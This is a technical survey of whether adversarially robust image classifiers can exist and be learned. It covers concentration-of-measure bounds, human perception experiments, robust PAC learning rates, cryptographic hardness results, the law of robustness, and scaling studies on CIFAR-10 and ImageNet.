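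In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption directly. They looked for an error region that contains a required share of a dataset's images and, when enlarged, takes in as few additional images as possible. For ℓ∞ distance, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. The table compares their regions with the networks of Mądry and colleagues.

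| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Region found: before and after enlargement | Trained network: clean error and error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% |

On MNIST, the network did almost as well as the best region Mahloujifar and colleagues found. On CIFAR-10, concentration explains at most 29 of the 53 percentage points of error under attack, and probably much less, because a better search could find a region that grows more slowly. A smaller CIFAR-10 region, with 5.94% of the test images, grew to 18.13% at 8/255, so concentration alone did not rule out a robust accuracy of about 82%. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead and raised this estimate of the possible robust accuracy to over 93%. For ℓ2 changes of length 0.49, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew only from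 5.14% to 5.83%.

Nobody has trained a classifier whose errors fall in these regions, and according to the 2019 paper, doing so may be infeasible. An error here means that the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the altered image, so a perfect classifier is robust by definition, even if the true label changes with every grey level. These measurements therefore remove one reason to think that robust classifiers are impossible, but they do not establish that true labels stay the same throughout a norm ball.

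### How far apart the classes are

In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. It was about 0.21 for CIFAR-10, or 54 grey levels, and about 0.18 for a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is therefore robust on every CIFAR-10 training image to changes of up to 27 grey levels per pixel, more than three times the usual radius of 8. Yang and colleagues concluded that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets, and that the usual tradeoff between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods.

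The distances between sampled images of different classes are weaker evidence for a robust classifier than they seem. Noise images labelled by coin toss are even better separated, because two images of uniform noise almost always differ by nearly 1 in some pixel value, but nobody can predict the label of a new one. On the 500-dimensional sphere, random points were at least 1.25 apart, while classification errors lay 0.18 from them. A finite sample in high dimensions leaves large gaps between its points, so a wide gap between sampled cats and dogs does not rule out unsampled images of cats and dogs that are much closer together.

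Lower bounds from optimal transport, the theory of how to match one distribution to another most efficiently, have the same weakness. Arjun Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Prateek Mittal derived such bounds in 2019. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are within 2ε of each other, some image lies within ε of both, and any label a classifier gives that image is wrong for at least one of them. The bound comes from pairing as many such cats and dogs as possible, using each photograph only once. Each pair forces at least one error, so 100 pairs among 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs mean a robust error of at least 5%.

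At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, two images can be perturbed into the same image only if they differ by at most 16 grey levels at every pixel. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 54 apart, so the bound on this sample is zero. Prescott and colleagues likewise note that the transport bound is close to zero for ℓ∞ attacks. A positive bound would have been evidence that no robust classifier exists, but a bound of zero may only mean that the sample is too small.

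### Data confined to small regions

The argument of Shafahi and colleagues also gives a condition that the data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. If a label covers at most half of the cube, the points inside it that are far from its boundary fill a tiny share of the volume, so a classifier can be robust on most images of a class only if most of those images lie in that share. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that whenever a robust classifier exists, the data must be confined in this way to a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. How tightly the data must be confined depends on the classifier. If 95% of images are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust, and the data need hardly be confined at all.

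A robust classifier exists if the images of each class are confined to a small region and these regions are far enough apart. Small regions alone aren't sufficient, because the regions for cats and dogs could still touch. For photographs, the separation between regions is much harder to check.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how confined the images in three datasets are: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 food dishes, and pictures from 10 image generators. They created at least 30,000 versions of each class's images by cropping, rotating and filtering, then found the smallest box that contains them, with its sides along the directions in which they vary most. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values, so for a given n a larger λ means a smaller box. For the dishes, λ averaged 0.82 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.27 at 96 by 96.

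With λ = 2.27, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee unless the mean squared change per value exceeds about 0.72, on a scale where turning an all-black image white counts as 1. The boxes are probably too small, since the 30,000 versions came from only 500 original photographs of each dish. But the attacks in the study had mean squared changes below 0.001, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about them even if the boxes were much larger.

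The same study found that attacks became easier at higher resolutions. On the dishes, an attacker had to change values by about 4.5 grey levels (root mean square) to overturn 90% of the correct answers from the most robust network at 64 by 64 pixels. At 400 by 400 pixels, 1.9 grey levels were enough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

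Geometry alone does not force this decline. A classifier could shrink the large image by averaging blocks of pixels and pass the result to the small network. Averaging never increases the root mean square change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a change per value as fooling the small network, and its clean accuracy would be the same. Training on large images did not produce such a classifier, perhaps because fine detail that is easy to disturb helped the networks classify clean images.

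### Human vision as evidence

Human vision is the strongest reason to think that a robust classifier exists. People recognise objects in photographs accurately, and the changes that fool ordinary networks rarely fool them. If people give the same label to every image in a norm ball, then at least one physical system computes a robust function of the image, regardless of what the theorems imply about noise.

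Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a bound for any way of sorting all possible images of a given size into classes, including the way people do it. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 grey levels, their formula implies that if a class contains no more than half of all possible images, an ℓ2 change of about 6.3 can move more than 99% of its images to another class. This is close to the ℓ2 radius of 6.09 needed to contain the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ ball.

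The bound counts every possible image equally, and photographs are a tiny share of them, so the theorem is compatible with people being robust on nearly every photograph. Most possible images that someone would barely recognize as a cat are close to static, so a small change can easily make the cat unrecognizable. Dai and Gifford give the example of line drawings, in which a few dark lines change a small share of the pixels on a blank page but give it a meaning.

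In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for roughly 70 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Changes of up to 32 grey levels per pixel value, designed to fool several networks at once, made people choose the wrong class more often. The changes had much less effect when they were flipped upside down before being added to the photographs, so the cause wasn't simply a loss of image quality. These changes were eight times the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ radius. The result shows that people can be fooled at a glance, but the experiment didn't test careful viewing.

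Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in 2023. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two grey levels. The effect was small, and a preference between two pictures of a vase does not mean that anyone mistook the vase for a cat. This is like a network's scores shifting without changing its top label. A shift of this kind could change the answer for a picture that people already find ambiguous.

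At larger radii, people change their answers. In 2023, Guy Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks to design image changes of ℓ2 length 30, which is about 20 grey levels per pixel value if spread evenly. These usually changed people's answers. Changes of the same length designed with ordinary networks hardly affected people, so an experimenter who had used only ordinary networks would have wrongly concluded that people are robust at radius 30.

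Human robustness is as hard to establish as that of a new defence, because a better attack could lower the radius at which people fail. Nobody can compute gradients through a person, so every experiment so far has borrowed its attacks from networks. Robustness can be established for changes that nobody can detect. If viewers can't tell two images apart better than by chance, their labels can't differ systematically, because such a difference would distinguish the images. But Veerabadran's result at two grey levels suggests that this argument covers only very small radii.

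### Small, middle and large radii

Smoothed classifiers already certify the correct label for most ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 1, so a robust classifier exists for those photographs. None of the concentration theorems rules out robustness at this radius for the rest, and people's answers suggest no obstacle except on ambiguous images. At radius 30, no classifier can keep one label throughout the ball around a photograph and also agree with people, who see a different object in some of the images in that ball.

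The usual ℓ∞ balls lie between these cases. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the small study of human labels by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests a ceiling of roughly 90% on accuracy under attack, well above the best score of 73.71%. The study used attacks on only one network, so the ceiling could be lower.

ImageNet still lacks a measurement of how often people with unlimited time change their label when images are altered by the strongest available attacks, at each radius from about 3 to 30. The experiment would need thousands of photographs, because the safe radius depends on the object's size and contrast. Experimenters could also use people's answers to improve the attacks over several rounds, as researchers do when they test a defence. Each round could only lower the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy. The best network tested by Reznik and colleagues scored 62.3% under AutoAttack. If the ceiling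 settled near 95% at ℓ∞ radius 4/255, most of the gap between the two figures would have to come from how networks learn.

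## Whether a robust classifier can be learned

*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee et al., 2019) gives four possible explanations for why every known image classifier is fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Theorists have built artificial tasks in which data or computation is the obstacle, but researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble those tasks. Later work added a fifth possibility, that today's networks are too small.

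### A task where robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all of its training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. On MNIST the gap was small. A large gap usually means the network needs more training examples, so they asked how many more robustness requires.

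The model has two classes, labelled y = ±1. Each input is a vector of d values equal to yθ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, where θ is an unknown vector whose entries have a typical size of 1. The noise may be much larger than the signal, with σ up to a constant times d^(1/4).

One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d = 150,528, as for an ImageNet input, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 12. Each weight is then almost entirely noise, but the small signals in the 150,528 weights add up, and the classifier is right about 99.6% of the time.

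An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε lowers a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. If the weights were exactly θ, the classifier would withstand almost any ε below 1. Noise in the learned weights makes their absolute sum nearly ten times larger, so an ε of about 0.1 fools the classifier on half of all inputs. Averaging 45 examples cuts this noise from 12 to 1.8, and the classifier is then over 99% accurate even at ε = 0.5. In general, the number of examples must grow in proportion to ε²σ². At the highest noise level the model allows, σ² is proportional to √d, so robust learning takes on the order of ε²√d examples, while ordinary learning takes one.

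Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method does much better. Suppose the entries of θ are Gaussian draws. From n examples, a learner can get only an estimate z of θ and a margin of error, which is the same for both classes. An attacker can subtract z from every input of class +1 and add z to every input of class −1. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has only the n examples, so no classifier learned from them does better than chance. The attack stays within its limit as long as no entry of z exceeds ε, and with few examples the entries of z are small. The proof loses a factor of log d. At σ = 12 and ε = 0.5, it rules out learning from one example but not from two.

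The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all 1 or −1, with some of them flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and can then learn from a single example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which suggests that success on MNIST is a poor predictor of success on photographs.

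On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on clean images stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than accuracy under attack did. This agrees qualitatively with the model, but it does not show that the factor for photographs is √d, which depends on the model's assumption of a particular amount of independent noise in every value.

### How perfect adversarial training can fail

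The Gaussian model assumes a particular data distribution, but guarantees in learning theory more often hold for every distribution, given only a class of classifiers and its VC dimension. For ordinary learning, picking any classifier in the class that fits the training examples is enough. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that the robust version of this rule can fail, even if adversarial training finds the true worst case in every perturbation set.

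In their construction for 300 images, every image has the label +1 and no two perturbation sets overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs −1 at 100 flawed points, one in each of the perturbation sets of 100 different images, and +1 everywhere else. The class contains one classifier for each choice of 100 images, and no two classifiers share a flawed point. The class's VC dimension is only 1.

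Suppose that the data come from 200 of the images. One classifier has all its flaws on the other 100, so it is perfectly robust. A learner that has seen 100 of the 200 can avoid flaws on those. The data also come from half of the 200 images it has not seen, but it cannot tell which half. Whichever classifier it picks, on average about 50 of the 100 flaws will fall on images the data come from, for a robust error of 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined such families in ever larger sizes to obtain a single class of VC dimension 1 on which every learner that must choose a classifier from the class fails, however many examples it has.

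A learner can avoid this problem if it may output a classifier from outside the class. Any three different classifiers in the class have their flaws at different points, so a majority vote among them answers +1 everywhere. Montasser and colleagues proved that a more elaborate vote works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. But the number of examples in their bound could be exponential in the VC dimension, because it also depended on the dual VC dimension. This is the VC dimension of the class when inputs and classifiers swap roles. For a class of VC dimension 20, it can be as high as 2,097,151.

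### Robust learning at the ordinary rate

Two papers from 2026 removed this factor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and slightly later Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case. Suppose the class has VC dimension v and contains a perfectly robust classifier. To bring the robust error below γ with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

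(v + log(1/δ)) / γ

examples, up to a constant factor. The perturbation set does not appear in the formula. Hanneke and Shaeiri developed the main ideas with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and their proof is short enough to give here.

The basic version of their method has two steps:

1. For every subset of the m training examples, find a classifier in the class that is right on the whole perturbation set of every example in the subset.
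2. To label a new input, take a majority vote among all 2^m classifiers.

A typical subset contains about half of the examples. Training all 2^m classifiers is infeasible, but classifiers trained on a random sample of the subsets give nearly the same vote.

One can test the method by leaving out one of the m examples, holding the vote among the classifiers trained without it, and checking whether the vote gives the wrong label for any allowed change to that example. Let q be the number of failures when this is done for every example. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60v, however large m is.

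For each of the q failures, we choose one altered input, the witness, on which the vote is wrong. Half of all subsets omit the original example, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets must be wrong on the witness. So at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers are wrong on each witness, and the classifiers are wrong on at least q/4 witnesses on average. Therefore, at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong on at least q/5 witnesses.

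By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension at most v can produce at most (eq/v)^v patterns of right and wrong answers on q fixed inputs, where e is about 2.718 and q is at least v. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore comes from at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/v)^v) of all subsets.

But the same pattern must also be rare. A classifier trained on a subset that contains an example is right on that example's witness, because the witness is one of the changes it was trained to withstand. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all of the q/5 or more examples that it gets wrong. The share of subsets that do so is at most 2^(−q/5). Putting the two limits together gives

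2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q. At v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,609, so the inequality already fails, which gives the limit of 60v. Since a new example is no different from one left out, the average robust error of the vote is at most about 60v/m. A further vote, among classifiers built from training sets of different sizes, turns this bound on the average into one that holds with high probability.

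The proof needs only one witness per example, so the size of the perturbation set does not matter. Each classifier in the vote may still be fooled on nearly every image, as long as different changes fool different classifiers. To fool the vote, an attacker has to find one change that fools half of the classifiers.

Montasser also votes among robustly trained classifiers, but draws each training set at random with replacement. He proved that the number of training runs must grow with the dual VC dimension. For some classes, a learner that makes fewer runs fails however many examples it has, whereas ordinary learning needs only three runs and a vote. For many natural classes, the dual dimension is at most a power of the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri also obtained the best possible rate when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Coming within γ of the best robust error in the class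 then takes about (v + log(1/δ))/γ² examples.

### Why the theorem and the Gaussian model agree

The 2026 theorem is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning can need √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, because the theorem bounds the worst case over all distributions and the proof concerns the Gaussian model, an unusually easy distribution. Linear classifiers on ImageNet-sized inputs have a VC dimension of about 150,000. For some distributions, getting their error below 1% takes on the order of 15 million examples even without an attacker, and by the theorem an attacker increases this worst case by at most a constant factor. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning took 45 in the calculation above, both far below 15 million. An attacker can therefore remove much of the advantage of easy data without raising the number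 of examples needed above the worst case.

Photographs seem to be easy data in this sense. VGG16, the ImageNet network from the verification competition, has 138 million weights and a VC dimension of roughly that size. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the bound of 60v/m puts the error rate below about 6,500, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% would take about 83 billion images, or 1.4 billion if the constant were 1 instead of 60. The same kind of bound is just as uninformative for ordinary accuracy, yet ordinary networks do well on new photographs. Something about photographs, or about how training chooses among networks, explains this success, but VC theory doesn't describe it. How much of that advantage remains under attack is an open question.

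The method may still be useful without the bound. Networks can be adversarially trained in parallel on random halves of a dataset and then vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether this would improve accuracy under attack on real data. There are two reasons to doubt that it would. PGD doesn't always find the worst change to a training image, so each network may fail on perturbation sets that it must classify correctly for the proof to hold. Attacks also often transfer between networks, so the networks may share the same flaws.

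### Learning tasks built from cryptography

Bubeck and colleagues argue that data is probably not the main obstacle. If a robust classifier exists for each distribution in some finite family, the number of examples needed to find a good one grows only with the logarithm of the family's size. They extend this to images that come approximately from a neural generator, where the number of examples grows roughly with the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. For ten million weights and ten layers, that product is 100 million before logarithmic factors, which is small only compared with an exponential number. The search may also take exponential time, because it amounts to trying every candidate classifier.

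They then constructed tasks in which no efficient method can replace this search. In one of them, an input of class 0 is a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. An input of class 1 is a 1 followed by truly random bits. Reading the first bit gives perfect accuracy on clean data, but an attacker can flip that bit, so a robust classifier has to distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones. Someone who holds a secret key can do this quickly, so an efficient robust classifier exists. Without the key, the task is infeasible under a standard cryptographic assumption, so no efficient learner can find that classifier, no matter how many examples it collects.

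Their other task needs no cryptographic assumption but restricts the learner to statistical queries, which return only approximate averages over the data. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, work this way. The classes differ in a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, and many of the averages along those directions match those of plain noise. A linear rule still classifies clean inputs, but robust learning takes an exponential number of queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

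Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the key in the pseudorandom task only helps against an attacker who changes a fixed number of bits, because the classifier has to try every way of changing them back. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which can recover a damaged string. In their version, the robust classifier withstands changes to an eighth of all the bits, and learning it is still infeasible if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all cryptography depends on such functions. In another of their tasks, a learner can produce convincing new examples of each class but still can't learn to classify them robustly. They also constructed tasks where robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run.

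These tasks do resemble images in that each has an easily learned signal that an attacker can destroy, much like the fragile patterns that ordinary networks pick up in photographs. Each also has a robust signal that is harder to learn, but here the resemblance is weaker, because people have learned from experience to recognize the robust signal in photographs and need no key to do so.

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, then it yields a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if image classification yielded cryptography, and they suggest that for natural tasks nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

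This is a good argument against the extreme case, but robust classification could still be difficult. In these theorems, a task is "hard" only if one efficient attacker can reduce every efficient learner to guessing. Classifying photographs could be hard in a milder way, with no practical method exceeding 80% accuracy under attack, and nobody could build a cipher from that. "Efficient" also means only that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, so an efficient learner could still need far more computation than is feasible.

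### The law of robustness

The obstacle could also be the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on how smooth a network of a given size can be. Suppose a network with p weights fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least about

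√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and on how closely the network fits. Fitting n labels at all takes roughly n weights. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd, which is d times as many.

The proof starts with one function f of Lipschitz constant L, fixed before anyone sees the data. The data must satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that a slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. So either the inputs where f is near +1 or those where it is near −1 have a total probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). If the labels are coin tosses, the chance that f fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Unless p is at least nd/L², it is very unlikely that any of them fits all the examples.

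The limit is nearly exact, because a function made of one smooth bump around each training example fits all the labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1 and takes n(d + 1) numbers to describe. However, this function gives no useful prediction for a photograph that is far from every training image. Having enough parameters to satisfy the law is therefore necessary for fitting the training set smoothly, but doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images.

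Bubeck and Sellke estimated how many weights a robust network for ImageNet would need, though they describe the estimate as highly speculative. They replaced d with an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. This gave 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust networks of the time.

Bubeck and Sellke counted 14 million images, the size of the full ImageNet collection, but the commonly used thousand-class version has 1.28 million training images. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the number of images and on the effective dimension. The effective dimension of 40 is a published estimate that Bubeck and Sellke cite, though they warn that it may be too low for their purpose.

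| Training images | Effective dimension | Weights needed (n × d) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| 1.28 million | 150,528 (every value) | 193 billion |
| 1.28 million | 2,000 | 2.6 billion |
| 1.28 million | 40 | 51 million |

Some existing networks are larger than the last figure, and LipNeXt's two billion weights come close to the one above it, so we can't tell from the law whether today's ImageNet networks are too small. A check against MNIST has the same problem. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires one to ten million weights. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 weights, then rose to about 95% at three million. The law's estimate is closer to these results than the classical rule of one weight per example, but the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞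 attacks, while the law concerns fit to the training data and ℓ2 distance.

Stopping training early can also avoid the law, which applies only to networks whose training error is below the level of the label noise. Early stopping is sensible anyway, because Leslie Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that continued adversarial training can keep lowering the loss on training images while accuracy under attack on new images gets worse. Shrinking a large robust network into a small one doesn't help, because the law applies to the small network too. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote among many networks may act somewhat like one larger network, but no theorem connects the two results.

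*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the data. It finds that extra weights can still help when the number of examples is a power of d. Once there are far more than e^d examples, a smooth function that fits them all may not exist, however many weights the model has. No image collection approaches e^150,528 examples, so this limit would matter only if the effective dimension of photographs were very low.

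### What more data and computation have bought

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has improved much since Schmidt and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Much of the progress came from generated images. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, most of them from an image generator, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A network that saw only generated images reached 71.7%.

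This supports the view that robustness needs more examples, but it doesn't fit the Gaussian model well. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and 55 times the original training set would be under three million images. The generators were also trained on CIFAR-10, so the information they supplied was in some sense already in the 50,000 photographs, but adversarial training alone had failed to extract it. This suggests that the algorithm is as much the problem as a shortage of data.

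To find out how far scaling could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million images of varying quality. They fitted the loss under attack with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. B and E depend on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E remains. With good images, the best use of extra computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their datasets. By following the formula, the team trained a network with 79 million weights that beat the previous best, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point for the same amount of computation.

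With unlimited data of perfect quality, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. Their best run used slightly more than 10²¹, so the prediction extends the curve almost a billionfold beyond the data. The exact figure is therefore not very reliable, but the predicted leveling off is more convincing, since large increases in computation raised accuracy by only a few points, as they do for certified networks. The steady improvement is evidence that CIFAR-10 is unlike the cryptographic tasks, where an efficient learner would do no better than guessing however much data it had.

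Some attacked images no longer match their labels, so part of the remaining gap is not a failure of learning. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong under attack, and judged 727 of them invalid. Excluding those raises the network's score to 79.49%. The corresponding estimate for people is 96.46%, assuming they would get right every image that the network did. Three team members are a small sample, but a gap of 17 points is too large for bad labels alone to explain.

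Nobody has clearly beaten 73.71% since. The runner-up scored higher on AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell under a further attack. None of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's 2026 survey dates from after 2024. On CIFAR-100, which spreads the same number of training images over a hundred classes, the average robust model scores 32.12% under attack, compared with 53.44% on CIFAR-10. This gap is consistent with a shortage of examples per class, but clean accuracy is also lower on CIFAR-100.

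On ImageNet, the 30 robust models in Bunzel's survey average 73.12% accuracy on clean images and 46.69% under attack at radius 4/255, compared with 62.3% under attack for the best model that Reznik and colleagues tested. Bartoldson and colleagues left other datasets to future work, and repeating their experiment on ImageNet would help to distinguish between the explanations. If accuracy under attack kept rising with more training images at a fixed network size, the main limit would be a lack of data. If it rose only when the network grew too, Bubeck and Sellke's guess about size would look more plausible. If it stopped rising well below human accuracy despite more images and larger networks, the most likely cause would be adversarial training itself.
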